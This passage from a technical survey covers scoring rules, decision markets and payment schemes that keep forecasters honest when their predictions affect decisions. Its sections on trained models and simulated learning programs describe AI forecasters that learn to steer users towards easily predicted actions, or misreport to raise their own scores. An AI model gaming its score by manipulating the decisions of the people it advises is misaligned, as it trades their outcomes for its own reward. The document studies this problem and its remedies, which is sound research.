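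*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) studies payments for advice in natural language. It attributes the whole problem to how following advice changes what anyone can observe. One remedy it lists is to score the adviser on a proxy or on something that happens before the decision. For example, the town could score forecasts of how each defence will perform in a scale model, if those results predict performance on the real river well.

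### When a trained model has this incentive

A paid expert can work out how the town decides and choose a forecast accordingly. A trained model has a similar incentive only if its training favours forecasts for their effect on the decision.

Suppose a model reports a chance for each measure, and the town builds the embankment with a probability π that rises smoothly with the embankment's reported chance. Write L₁ for the expected Brier loss of the embankment forecast and L₂ for that of the dredging forecast. The model's expected loss is

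πL₁ + (1 − π)L₂

If training raises the embankment forecast slightly, the loss changes by

π × (change in L₁) + (L₁ − L₂) × (change in π)

The first term pulls the forecast towards the truth and is zero when the forecast is honest. The second term is the effect of changing the decision. With honest forecasts in the town's example, L₁ − L₂ is 0.25 − 0.1875 = 0.0625, so raising the embankment forecast increases the loss, and training lowers the forecast. As the forecast falls below the truth, L₁ grows, which strengthens the second term, and π falls, which weakens the pull back towards the truth.

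Training on past data involves only the first term. If the records show that a town built an embankment ten years ago, no prediction can change that, so the model can lower its loss only by predicting the results of embankments more accurately. It may still make errors, but the loss does not reward them. If towns with the worst floods tended to build embankments, and the records omit flood severity, embankments will look less effective than they are. A model that wrongly rejects embankments may also never get the data that would correct it, because the towns it advises will stop building them.

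Hudson tested the difference in an artificial task with eight actions and eight outcomes, where a randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated user was more likely to choose actions with better predicted results. Hudson trained models on log loss and deliberately let the gradient run through the user's choice. The models became very accurate about the actions the user chose. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first but then dropped sharply, and from that point the user's results stopped improving. When Hudson removed the part of the gradient that ran through the choice for a model that had already learned to steer the user's choice, the model steered less and the user did better.

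Every action in this task had some chance of being chosen, so random choice does not prevent a forecaster from steering the decision unless the score also corrects for how likely each action was.

Developers would not normally run a gradient through people's decisions, but Hudson describes four other routes to the same behaviour:

- A model might search through possible predictions and choose the one with the highest expected score, either by design or because training produced such a search.
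- Developers or markets might select models by their scores.
- A model trained only on past data might start to steer when it is deployed somewhere it knows that its predictions affect outcomes.
- Developers might build powerful models by some process that doesn't rely on gradients.

Selection requires the fewest assumptions about what happens inside a model. Suppose a region uses several models to advise different towns and each year keeps those with the best Brier scores. In towns like the one above, a model that underestimates embankments by accident scores about −0.19, while an accurate model scores −0.25. The region keeps the inaccurate model, even if nothing in that model represents the towns' decisions. The search and deployment routes depend on what a model has learned to aim for, which Hudson's experiments do not test.

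Training a model on the results of decisions does not create the incentive if the decisions don't affect what anyone observes. *RL-PaO* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model that predicts the next day's solar power. An optimiser uses the predictions to schedule a battery and purchases from the grid, and the model's reward combines the resulting cost with its prediction error. The schedule doesn't affect how much the sun shines, so the model cannot avoid a difficult forecast by changing the schedule. On a year of data from the University of Osaka, this method lowered costs by 25% compared with a model trained only for accuracy, and by 5% compared with a standard decision-focused method. The advantage may be overstated, because the researchers used the same year to select and evaluate the models.

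### Decision-focused learning without the missing outcomes

Outcomes that depend on decisions create another difficulty besides steering. Traffic sensors could record the travel time on the road the driver didn't take, but there is no way to measure what an action would have caused if nobody took it. Suppose a shop charged 10 for a product yesterday and sold 30, and a new demand model would have set the price at 12. The model's decision loss depends on how many the shop would have sold at 12, which nobody knows.

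Cristian, Harsha and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Learning and Endogenous Decision-Making*, avoid the missing outcomes by training the model to reproduce the costs of decisions that people actually took. Each past record contains the circumstances x, the decision v and the outcome z. The model predicts an outcome f(x, v), and c gives the cost of a decision and an outcome together. Training minimises the sum, over all the records, of

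(c(v, f(x, v)) − c(v, z))²

To make a new decision, an optimiser looks for the one with the lowest predicted cost.

The resulting forecasts can differ from the true mean. Suppose a baker stocks 10 loaves, and either 5 or 15 customers come, with equal probability. Each customer who leaves without a loaf adds 1 to the baker's loss, so the average loss is 2.5. A forecast of 10 customers, the true mean, would imply no loss, so the method learns to forecast 12.5, which implies the correct average loss. If the baker stocks 5 loaves, the average loss is 5 and the forecast becomes 10. The forecast changes with the baker's stock even though the number of customers doesn't depend on it. It gives the baker the correct average loss for each decision, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know how many customers to expect.

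Past decisions are fixed, so the model cannot lower its loss by influencing which decisions are made. But the data don't correct its predictions for decisions that nobody has tried. An optimiser searching for the best predicted outcome will tend to find decisions about which the model is too optimistic.

Cristian and colleagues therefore add a cautious version, which scores each decision by the least favourable prediction from any model that fits the data almost as well as the best one. Suppose the shop has only ever charged between 8 and 12. Two models might agree within that range but predict revenues of 400 and 100 at a price of 20. The cautious version uses the 100, so it chooses a price of 11 over 20 if all the models predict revenue of about 300 at 11.

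In a pricing test with simulated demand, the cautious version earned over 30% more than the alternatives. With the caution turned off, the method did about as well as the alternatives. This is not surprising, because revenue is price times demand, so a seller needs to know only the mean demand at each price. When demand responded to price in a more complicated way, the most cautious setting did worse than milder ones.

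Matching the loss to the decision's costs matters more when the decision depends on more than the mean, as the baker's does. In a test on stocking five products, the method did better than forecasting mean demand.

One test used real electricity data and a decision that affects only what the operator knows. The operator schedules a day's generation in advance, then chooses one hour at which to revise the schedule using the demand seen so far. Waiting longer gives better information but leaves the poorer schedule in place for longer. Compared with choosing the hour by the new method, always revising at the same hour cost about 20% more, using a model that predicted the cost of each hour directly cost 7.5% more, and choosing perfectly in hindsight would have cost about 8% less.

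The cautious version also avoids some actions, but it marks them down because the data provide little information about them, whereas the hydrologist avoids actions whose results are hard to predict. If embankments had kept half of a thousand similar towns dry, every model that fitted the data would put the chance of success near 50%, so the cautious version would barely mark the embankment down.

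## Decision markets and choosing actions at random

A decision maker can make honesty strictly best for every forecast she receives by choosing her action partly at random. She must give every action some chance of being chosen, and divide each forecaster's score by the probability of the action she took. Researchers worked out this method for decision markets, in which many people forecast the results of each action and the final forecasts guide the choice. The drawback is that she must sometimes take an action she knows is worse.

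### One market for each action

In a simple prediction market, the organiser publishes a starting forecast. Each trader then replaces the current forecast and receives the score of the new one minus the score of the old one, as in the market Boutilier considered. Under the Brier score, a trader who believes the probability is 0.7 expects to gain 0.2² = 0.04 by changing the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7. She can't change the forecast she replaced, so subtracting its score doesn't affect her incentive to be honest.

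A decision market consists of several such markets, one for each action. The current forecast in each market is its price, and the decision maker compares the final prices to choose an action. She can then observe only that action's result. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) credits Robin Hanson with proposing decision markets in 1999. Hanson suggested voiding the markets for the other actions, so that nobody gains or loses in them.

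Voiding the markets for actions not taken lets traders profit from misreports. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a company uses market prices to estimate the chance that investing in solar or wind energy would make a profit, and it will invest in whichever has the higher final price. The last trader believes that solar is overpriced and that wind is priced correctly.

| | Current price | Last trader's belief | Honest report | Misreport |
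|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Wind | 2/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 0 |
| Company's choice | | | Wind | Solar |
| Trader's expected payment | | | 0 | 2/9 |

If she is honest, the company chooses wind. She didn't change wind's price, so she earns nothing, and her correction to solar's price is void. If she also claims that wind has no chance of making a profit, the company chooses solar and pays her for correcting its price. The example uses the doubled version of the Brier score, so her expected payment is 2 × (2/3 − 1/3)² = 2/9. She loses nothing on the false claim about wind, because the wind market is void. The company's chance of a profit falls from 2/5 to 1/3.

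This trader steers the company towards the action whose price she can improve most, whereas the hydrologist steered the town towards the action that was easier to forecast. Paying a bonus when the chosen action succeeds could fix the hydrologist's incentive but not the trader's, because the bonus would raise the scores of the new forecast and the old one equally and so cancel out of the difference between them.

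The misreport is risky if other people can still trade. Someone who shares the trader's beliefs could profitably raise wind's price from 0 back to 2/5. The company would then choose wind, and the first trader would expect to lose 2 × (2/5)² = 0.32 from lowering wind's price.

Exaggerating an inferior action's prospects is safer. Suppose the price is 0.6 for solar and 0.3 for wind, and a trader believes the right prices are 0.6 and 0.5. Correcting wind's price honestly would earn her nothing, because the company would still choose solar. If she raises wind's price to 0.61, the company chooses wind. Under the ordinary Brier score, she then expects to gain (0.5 − 0.3)² − (0.61 − 0.5)², or about 0.028. If later traders change the prices so that the company chooses solar, her trade is void and she loses nothing. Another trader with the same beliefs has no reason to lower wind's price to 0.5, because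 that would void the wind market. Chen and Kash credit Othman and Sandholm with showing that every score can be manipulated in a similar way when the decision maker follows the max rule.

A trader can also profit without stating anything false. In *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment*, York, Dahleh and Parkes (2021) describe a lender with one loan to give and two possible borrowers. The market prices their chances of repaying at 0.8 and 0.6, but a trader believes they are 0.9 and 0.89. If she corrects both prices, the first borrower gets the loan and she expects to gain 0.1² = 0.01 under the Brier score. If she corrects only the second, that borrower gets the loan and she expects to gain 0.29², or about 0.084.

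Chen and Kash point out that these incentives disappear for traders who are sure the final prices will be right whatever they do. Such a trader believes she can't influence the choice, so an ordinary proper score is enough to keep her honest. People who trade just before the market closes have the least reason to believe this.

### Dividing the score by the probability

To remove the incentive to steer, the company must give every action some chance and adjust the payments. Let π(a) be the probability with which it takes action a after seeing the final prices. If it takes action a and observes outcome x, a trader who changed that action's price from q to r receives

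[S(r, x) − S(q, x)] / π(a)

Write D(a) for the average of S(r, x) − S(q, x) under the trader's belief about action a. Her expected payment is the sum over all actions of

π(a) × D(a) / π(a) = D(a)

The probabilities cancel, so she expects to earn exactly what she would from a separate prediction market for each action if the company could observe all the results. She can't gain by changing the probabilities, and if S is strictly proper, she does best by reporting her belief about every action.

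Suppose the company now takes the action with the higher price 90% of the time and the other action 10% of the time. The honest trader from the example corrects solar's price, and the company takes solar with probability 0.1. When it does, she expects ten times 2/9, so she averages 2/9 overall. If she also lowers wind's price to 0, the company takes solar 90% of the time, but she still averages 2/9 from solar. She also loses an average of 0.32 on wind, so with the misreport she averages about −0.10 in total.

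Chen and colleagues compare the method to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be marked, students will neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and dividing the mark by that chance, so that each question counts equally on average.

The company can choose its probabilities after seeing the final prices, as long as traders trust that every action will have some chance of being chosen and that the company will divide by the true probability.

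Choosing actions at random isn't enough to ensure honest forecasts without the right payments, as Hudson's simulated user also showed. Chen and Kash give an example with two actions, where the decision maker takes each with probability proportional to its price. They use a score that is strictly proper for a single forecaster under this rule. If the prices are 0.8 and 0.7 and a trader agrees with both, her most profitable trade is to move both to 0.75. Her expected gain is only 0.005, but the new prices no longer show which action is better. A later trader with the same beliefs would leave them there.

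### Why every action needs a chance

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, proves that every strictly proper decision market must have full support. Suppose that the company would never choose solar at some final prices, and that later trades will lead to those prices whatever two particular traders report. The two traders agree about wind but disagree about solar, so their honest reports would differ. Nobody will observe solar's result, so, like Anna and Ben, both traders would expect the same payment as each other for any given report. Honesty therefore can't be strictly best for both.

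With a single forecaster there is a narrow exception, because her own report determines the probability of choosing each action. The town could rule out dredging when the hydrologist reports exactly a 0.5 chance of success, provided that her truthful expected score G is lowest there. If she believed 0.6, she would expect a higher score for saying so. But if she reported 0.501, the town would have to give dredging some chance of being chosen again. Chen and colleagues prove that arbitrarily close to any forecast that rules out an action, there is another that gives every action a chance. They doubt that the exception has any practical use.

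Strictly proper payments don't have to divide the whole score by the probability, but they all have a similar form. For yes-or-no outcomes, let r be the list of forecasts for all the actions, and let x be 1 if the chosen action a succeeds and 0 if it fails. Apart from side bets on which action the decision maker will take, with an average value of zero, the score is

G(r) − Σ Gᵢ′(r) rᵢ + Gₐ′(r) x / π(a)

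where G is a strictly convex function of the whole list and Gᵢ′ is its slope with respect to the forecast for action i. This is the tangent formula for ordinary scoring rules with one term divided by π(a). Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, derive both formulas from one general theorem. The difference between the scores for success and failure is Gₐ′(r)/π(a), so rarely taken actions call for large payments whatever strictly proper score the organiser uses.

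### What random choice costs

If the company takes an action 1% of the time, dividing the action's score by that probability multiplies the score by 100. Before this division, the trader who corrects solar's price in the solar example gains 2/3 if solar is unprofitable and loses 2/3 if it is profitable. The table shows her payments if the company usually chooses wind.

| Chance of taking solar | Multiplier | Her gain or loss if the company takes solar | Standard deviation of her payment | Fall in the company's chance of a profit |
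|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.33 | 0.9 | 3.3 percentage points |
| 10% | 10 | 6.67 | 2.1 | 0.67 points |
| 1% | 100 | 66.7 | 6.7 | 0.067 points |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 667 | 21.1 | 0.0067 points |

Her average payment is 2/9 in every row, so a risk-neutral trader wouldn't care which row applied. A more cautious trader might leave solar's price uncorrected rather than risk losing 66.7 for an average gain of 0.22. The organiser also has to make sure traders can pay, for example by requiring deposits that cover their largest possible losses.

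The organiser faces large payments too. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* shows that its possible loss has no upper limit if an action's probability can come arbitrarily close to zero. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest using a budget to set a minimum probability for each action. The organiser calculates the most it could owe for an action before dividing by the action's probability, then divides that amount by the budget to get the lowest probability it can afford. For solar, the most it could owe before that division is 2/3, so with a budget of 10 the company would have to take solar at least 6.7% of the time, because (2/3)/10 = 0.067. If the minimum probabilities add up to more than 1, the budget is too small. Otherwise, the organiser should give all the remaining probability to the best action, since changing the probabilities doesn't change its average payment.

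On average, the company pays for improvements to every forecast, including those for actions it is very unlikely to take. For example, it expects to pay 2/9 for a better forecast about solar even if it chooses wind 99.9% of the time.

A decision maker may also find it hard to keep the promise to choose at random. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* gives the example of a manager choosing between two software developers. After the market closes, the manager knows which of them will probably finish sooner, but must sometimes hire the slower one. Chen and colleagues call this "simply not credible behavior". Suppose the wrong choice would cost the firm $1 million. A 1% chance of making it costs only $10,000 on average, but if the slower developer is drawn, the manager can save the full million by ignoring the draw. If traders expect the manager to do this, they will treat the slower developer's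 chance of being hired as zero and are again free to misreport. The promise is easier to keep for small, frequent decisions, such as which advertisement to show.

Dividing by the probability also doesn't remove incentives that come from outside interests. A solar manufacturer could still benefit from pushing down wind's price, because this would raise the chance of a solar investment from 10% to 90%. The organiser would have to offset that benefit separately, as Boutilier's mayor did with the kickback.

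### Traders who mislead other traders

The guarantee of honesty applies to one trade at a time, so a trader who can trade again later may do better by misreporting first. For example, she could raise solar's price well above her belief, wait for others who assume she knows something to raise it further, and then profit from correcting it. Ordinary prediction markets have the same weakness, and dividing by the probability makes a decision market equivalent to a set of them.

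Theorists have shown that, under standard assumptions, prediction markets eventually combine all the traders' private information, even when traders plan ahead. Chen and colleagues explain that, because of the equivalence, this result carries over to decision markets if traders can't infer anything about one action from what they know about another. They leave the other case open, although it is probably common. For instance, a trader who has learned that electricity prices will fall knows something about both solar and wind.

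### Contracts instead of forecasts

Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, design a decision market in which people trade contracts, because most people are more used to buying and selling than to editing a list of probabilities. Each contract names an action a and an outcome. It pays 1/π(a) if the company takes that action and that outcome follows, and nothing otherwise. Here π(a) is the probability that the company takes action a. If traders believe that solar would make a profit with probability p, a contract on solar making a profit is worth π(solar) × p × 1/π(solar) = p, so its price can still serve as a forecast.

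Hanson's proposal would refund traders who bet on an action that the company didn't take. Under this design, traders lose what they paid if the company doesn't take the action, but their payout is larger if it does. A purchase therefore combines a scored forecast with a bet on which action the company will take. That bet has an expected value of zero, so expected payments are the same as in a market with scored forecasts, but different people bear the risks.

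Wang and Pfeiffer illustrate this with a log score and a trader who faces starting prices of 0.5. She raises the price of one outcome to 0.88 for the first action, and of one outcome to 0.73 for the second. The table gives the largest possible losses when the company takes the second action 10% or 1% of the time.

| Design | Chance of the second action | Trader's largest loss | Organiser's largest loss |
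|---|---|---|---|
| Scored forecasts | 10% | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Contracts | 10% | 2.1 | 7.9 |
| Scored forecasts | 1% | 62 | 38 |
| Contracts | 1% | 2.1 | 98 |

With contracts, the trader can lose only what she paid, so the organiser doesn't need to check whether she can cover further losses. But the organiser can't tell in advance how much it might owe, because traders can buy any number of contracts.

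Outside insurers could take over some of this risk. A bundle of one contract on each possible outcome of an action pays 1/π(a) if the company takes that action, whatever the outcome. Buying or selling bundles doesn't change the prices, so insurers could sell them without knowing anything about solar or wind. If they sell enough, the organiser's largest loss becomes predictable again.

Wang and Pfeiffer report that in earlier laboratory experiments, prediction markets performed about as well with contracts as with scored forecasts. When they wrote, nobody had made the same comparison for decision markets.

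### Simulated traders

Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, tested how simple learning programs trade. A decision maker chooses between two urns and wants one of the "red" type, in which two-thirds of the balls are red, rather than one-third as in the other type. Each program draws a ball from one of the urns, receives the current forecasts for both and revises them. It then adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher log score.

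In the first test, the decision maker took the urn with the higher final forecast 90% of the time and divided each score by the probability of the choice it had made. Groups of 3, 5, 9 and 15 programs all learned to report almost exactly the right probabilities. They did about as well as a single program that saw every ball, and the larger groups learned faster than it did. The decision maker got a red urn less often than it could have, because it took the less promising urn 10% of the time.

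In the second test, a single program advised a decision maker who always took the urn with the higher forecast. In most runs the program learned to report honestly, although it could have scored higher by misreporting. In other runs, it learned to understate the chance for one urn after drawing a red ball from the other. This made the decision maker more likely to take the urn the program had more information about, as the trader did by talking down wind. The same kind of misreport could also have raised the program's score after a blue ball, but it didn't learn to do this. A blue ball makes the urn it came from look worse, so the misreport has to be large to change the choice, and smaller misreports only lower the score. A program that learns through small adjustments is unlikely to find this strategy, but a program that can plan might find it.

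When three programs forecast under the same deterministic rule, the first learned to overstate the chances for both urns. The other two corrected most of the exaggeration, and the decision maker chose about as well as before. The first program received by far the largest share of the payments.

The first program's behaviour shows another problem with voided markets, which arises even if nobody tries to steer the decision. The program is scored on an urn only if that urn still has the higher forecast at the end, which is more likely when later programs draw encouraging balls from it. An urn that the decision maker takes is therefore more likely to be red than the first program's own ball suggested, so the program earns a better score by forecasting higher. Dividing by the probability removes this bias because it gives enough extra weight to the rare scores for urns with poor final forecasts.

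### Lending without random choice

Taking actions at random would be hard to accept in lending, where it would mean sometimes giving money to people who probably won't repay. York and colleagues propose a method for small loans in poor communities that avoids this. Several people who know the borrowers report each borrower's chance of repaying, without seeing one another's answers. The lender gives the loan to the borrower with the highest average report.

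Each recommender receives a payment if the borrower repays, but pays a charge if her report changed who got the loan. The charge equals the amount the other recommenders lose from that change, calculated from their reports. This is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a standard method from auction theory. Suppose Grace and two neighbours recommend borrowers for a single loan, and each receives 1/3 if the borrower repays.

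| | Borrower A | Borrower B |
|---|---|---|
| Grace's belief | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| First neighbour's report | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Second neighbour's report | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Average if Grace is honest | 0.73 | 0.67 |

If Grace is honest, A gets the loan and she expects 0.9/3 = 0.30. B would have got the loan without her report. Her neighbours would then have expected 0.50 between them, according to their own reports, but they expect only 0.43 with A. Grace therefore pays a charge of 0.07 and keeps 0.23 on average. If she understates A's chance so that B gets the loan, she pays no charge but expects only 0.5/3, or about 0.17.

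Grace's expected payment is always 0.50 less than the average chance for the borrower who gets the loan, where the average is taken over her true belief and her neighbours' reports. She can't change the 0.50, so she wants the loan to go to the borrower with the highest average. An honest report makes the lender choose that borrower.

If Grace knew what her neighbours had reported, many small misreports would make no difference to her. Since she doesn't know, almost any misreport could give the loan to the wrong borrower, which makes honesty strictly best. Her uncertainty about the other reports serves the same purpose as the random choice in a decision market. The full-support theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when honesty must be best whatever the final prices are.

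The method depends on several assumptions:

- The recommenders report simultaneously, so they can't learn from one another as traders do.
- Each recommender thinks that the others might hold any combination of beliefs. If she is almost sure what they will say, she has little reason to be careful.
- No recommender has too much influence. If the lender requires a minimum chance of repayment c, each person's weight in the average must be below both c and 1 − c. A minimum of 0.9 therefore requires more than ten recommenders.
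- The recommenders care only about their payments, not about helping relatives or friends get loans.

If the lender sets no minimum, each weight must be below one half, and a recommender can still add the same amount to every borrower's chance without affecting her payment. This doesn't harm the choice between borrowers.

York and colleagues also show that an ordinary score can reward false reports when money is limited. In their example, three recommenders assess two borrowers for one loan, and each receives a modified log score for the borrower who gets it. One recommender raises her expected payment from 0.07 to 0.17 by claiming that the first borrower has no chance of repaying. In August 2021, they reported that a first trial was under way in Uganda with 100 agricultural borrowers.

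## Paying the forecaster a share of the result

The hydrologist misled the town because she earned more from a predictable failure than from an uncertain success. Choosing a flood defence at random removes that incentive, but the town must then sometimes take one it knows is worse. The town can instead pay her more when the winter goes well. If enough of her pay depends on the result, she does best by guiding the town to the best defence, and the town can take it every time.

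### How large the bonus must be

Othman and Sandholm, who showed that no symmetric score works under the max rule, also found an asymmetric score that does. If the forecaster reports a chance r for the measure the town takes, she receives

2r − r² if the measure succeeds, and −r² if it fails

A forecaster who reports a probability r of success receives 2r − r² after a success and −r² after a failure. This is the Brier score plus a bonus of 1 for success. After a failure, the Brier score is −r². After a success, it is −(1 − r)² = −1 + 2r − r², and adding 1 gives 2r − r².

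With this bonus, G is p², so the hydrologist expects 0.25 if the town builds the embankment, which has a 50% chance of success, and 0.0625 if it dredges, which has a 25% chance. She no longer has a reason to understate the embankment's chance. Overstating it would not help either, because the score for the chosen measure is still strictly proper.

A town might hope to get the same effect with a smaller bonus, b. In that case

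G(p) = −p(1 − p) + bp = p² − (1 − b)p

The slope of this curve is 2p − (1 − b). It is lowest at p = 0, where it equals b − 1, so G rises everywhere only if b is at least 1. Suppose the hydrologist believes the embankment has a 0.3 chance of success and dredging a 0.1 chance.

| Bonus for success | Expected score if she guides the town honestly (0.3) | Expected score if she steers it to dredging (0.1) |
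|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| 0.5 | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

With a bonus of 0.5, she still earns more by steering the town to the worse measure.

In general, she steers whenever the two chances add up to less than 1 − b. If each chance is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, then with a bonus of 0.5 she steers one town in eight, and the towns stay dry 64.6% of the time, slightly less than the 66.7% they would get from honest forecasts. But the same bonus can fail completely on harder problems, where success is rare. If both chances are always below 0.25, she steers every town to its worse measure.

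Even a bonus of 1 gives only a weak incentive when success is very unlikely, because p² is nearly flat close to zero. Guiding the town to a measure with a 2% chance of success instead of a 1% chance raises her expected score by 0.0003 with a bonus of 1, and by 0.0103 with a bonus of 2.

No bonus is large enough to repair the log score. The slope of its G goes to minus infinity as p approaches zero, so any fixed bonus leaves a range of small chances where the less promising measure pays better. With a bonus of 1, this range runs up to about 0.27.

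### Selling shares at rising prices

Let x be 1 if the town stays dry and 0 if it floods. Othman and Sandholm's score is then 2r·x − r². The town could make the same payment by selling the hydrologist 2r shares, each paying 1 if the town stays dry, for a total of r².

With a bonus of b, she holds 2r − (1 − b) shares. If b is less than 1 and her report r is low enough, this number is negative, so she profits from a flood. For example, with a bonus of 0.5 and a report of 0.1, she receives 0.3 more if the town floods than if it stays dry.

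Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the idea to decisions with any number of outcomes. The decision maker has a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. The expert recommends an action and reports m, the utility he expects from it. The decision maker follows the recommendation, observes a utility of y, and pays according to a rule they both know. When expected utilities are positive and the decision maker has no private information, the simplest rule that rewards both an honest recommendation and an honest m is

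m·y − m²/2

Suppose the town measures the net benefit of a defence in millions of dollars, and each share pays the hydrologist $1,000 for every million. She starts with no shares and can buy fractions of a share. The price per share, in thousands of dollars, equals the number of shares she already holds. If she expects a benefit of 4 million, a share is worth $4,000 to her, so she buys until the price reaches $4,000, when she holds 4 shares. Because the price rose steadily from zero as she bought, she has paid 4²/2 = 8 thousand dollars in total. The town can read her expectation from the number of shares she bought, or she can report it and let the town work out the purchase.

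Suppose she believes that the embankment is equally likely to bring a benefit of 8 or 0, and that dredging is certain to bring 3. Her pay, in thousands of dollars, would be as follows.

| Recommendation | Reported mean | Pay if the result is good | Pay if it is bad | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embankment | 4 | 24 | −8 | 8 |
| Embankment | 3 | 19.5 | −4.5 | 7.5 |
| Embankment | 5 | 27.5 | −12.5 | 7.5 |
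| Dredging | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

When paid a share of the result, the forecaster earns most by recommending the embankment and reporting its true mean. Misreporting the mean by d lowers her expected pay by d²/2. An accuracy score would have favoured dredging, because its result is certain.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from degenerate cases, every payment that makes honesty optimal has a similar form. With no private information on the decision maker's side, it is

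F(m) + F′(m)(y − m)

where F is a convex function that never falls and F′ is its slope. This is the tangent formula for ordinary scoring rules, with expected utility in place of a probability and the added condition that the slope can't be negative. The slope is the number of shares the expert ends up with, and different price schedules correspond to different functions F. The simplest rule has F(m) = m²/2. Othman and Sandholm's score is exactly twice that rule, if success has a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0.

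A decision maker could also give the expert a fixed number of shares. F is then a straight line, and the expert still wants to recommend the best action but has no reason to report that action's expected utility accurately.

The decision maker may learn something relevant after consulting the expert. For example, the town might receive a seasonal weather forecast before it starts work. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's scheme, the expert recommends one action for each thing the decision maker might learn, and buys separate shares for each that pay only if the decision maker learns it. The hydrologist could recommend the embankment if the forecast is wet and dredging if it is dry. The town can also ask her how likely a wet forecast is and score her answer with an ordinary Brier score, since her advice can't change the weather.

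### Why the payment reveals only the expected utility

The shares show how much benefit the hydrologist expects, but not how likely the worst flood is. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this limit applies to any payment that makes honesty optimal for every possible belief. Apart from forecasts of the decision maker's own information, such a payment can strictly elicit only the recommendation and its expected utility.

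Suppose honest forecasters earned more on average from an action certain to bring 4 than from one equally likely to bring 8 or 0. Because expected pay changes continuously with the odds, they would still earn more from the certain 4 if the odds of getting 8 were slightly better than even. They would then recommend the certain 4, even though it is the worse action. If they instead earned more from the uncertain action, the same problem would arise with odds slightly below even. Both actions must therefore give an honest forecaster the same expected pay, V.

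Suppose a forecaster believes that an action has a quarter chance of bringing 8, a half chance of bringing 4 and a quarter chance of bringing 0. The mean is again 4, so reporting these chances honestly also earns V. This belief is an even mixture of the two above, so V is the average of what the same report would earn if the result were certain to be 4 and what it would earn if the result were equally likely to be 8 or 0. Neither amount can exceed V, or a forecaster with that belief would gain by misreporting, so both must equal V. Someone who believes that 8 and 0 are equally likely therefore loses nothing by claiming a half chance of 4.

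The payment must also be linear in the utility. If the town paid an extra prize for very good results, the hydrologist would prefer gambles to safe actions with the same expected utility. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems* gives the example of a payment that grows exponentially with utility, which sometimes makes an expert prefer a risky action with lower expected utility.

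When there are only two outcomes, the decision maker loses no information under the theorem, because the mean determines the whole distribution. With more outcomes, she must accept a tradeoff to get a full forecast. If she chooses at random, she can get full forecasts for every action, but she sometimes has to take a bad action. Two other methods give her a full forecast for the chosen action without random choice.

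One approach is to rule out close decisions. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* assumes that utility lies between 0 and 1 and that the decision maker knows any two actions differ in expected utility by more than some amount Δ. She can then pay the forecaster the utility plus Δ times a strictly proper score that also lies between 0 and 1. Steering her to a worse action would reduce his expected payment by more than Δ through the lost utility and raise it by at most Δ through the score, so he has no incentive to do it. Once the best action is settled, the score rewards him most for honestly reporting its full outcome distribution. The paper suggests that such a gap might exist for high-risk, high-reward actions such as a dangerous operation or a bold marketing campaign.

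Dividing the hydrologist's figures by 8 gives the embankment an expected utility of 0.5 and dredging 0.375. On a Brier score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an honest forecast earns 0.75 for the embankment and 1 for dredging. If the accuracy score is added with a weight of 0.1, she expects 0.575 from the embankment and 0.475 from dredging, so she guides the town to the embankment, which is the better choice. With a weight of 0.6, she expects 0.95 from the embankment and 0.975 from dredging, so she steers the town to dredging even though the embankment has the higher expected utility.

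This payment may still be useful to a town that can't rule out close decisions. With a weight of w, the hydrologist never gains by steering the town to an action that is worse by more than w. With a weight of 0.01, the town therefore loses at most 1% of the range between the worst and best outcomes, which is nearly the perfect guarantee that the theorem rules out. But a small weight also gives the hydrologist little reason to work carefully on the details of her forecast.

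The other way is to consult two experts. In an example from Oesterheld and Conitzer, one expert may know which action is best, while another knows how likely each outcome is under every action. The decision maker follows the first expert's recommendation and pays that expert in proportion to the resulting utility. She pays the second by the Brier score for a forecast of what the recommended action will lead to. This accuracy score doesn't reward misreporting, because the second expert has no influence on the choice. It could if the first expert saw the second's forecasts before recommending an action.

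### Which preferences allow an honest recommendation

The results so far assume that the decision maker wants to maximise her expected utility. Chen and colleagues ask which other preferences would let her get an honest recommendation from a single expert. They describe her preferences as a ranking of probability distributions over outcomes. A payment is a *recommendation rule* if the expert can maximise his expected pay only by recommending what she would choose if she shared his beliefs.

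They prove that, setting aside a technical condition about slopes, a recommendation rule exists exactly when some convex function is higher at whichever of any two distributions she strictly prefers. To construct the rule, she uses that function as G in the usual tangent formula. An honest expert then expects to earn the value of G at the distribution his recommendation leads to, so he recommends the action where G is highest. The condition is also necessary, because under any scoring rule the most an expert can expect to earn is a convex function of the distribution he believes in. If no convex function matches her preferences, then under any rule there are two distributions where he expects to earn at least as much from the one she likes less.

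Expected utility meets the condition because it is linear in the probabilities, and a linear function is convex. The condition also holds for decision makers who are averse to financial risk, as long as they pay the forecaster a share of their utility rather than their money. A town that minds losing a second million more than the first should also give the second million more weight in the hydrologist's pay.

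Convexity means that the decision maker never prefers a random mixture of two actions to the better of the two. Suppose a council can protect only one of two districts, and prefers to toss a coin because it thinks that is fairer than favouring either district. No convex function can rank the coin toss above both alternatives, so the council can't construct a recommendation rule for this preference.

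A town that dislikes unpredictable results does meet the condition. Suppose it ranks actions by their mean benefit minus k times the variance. This is a convex function of the distribution, and the tangent formula turns it into

y − k(y − m)²

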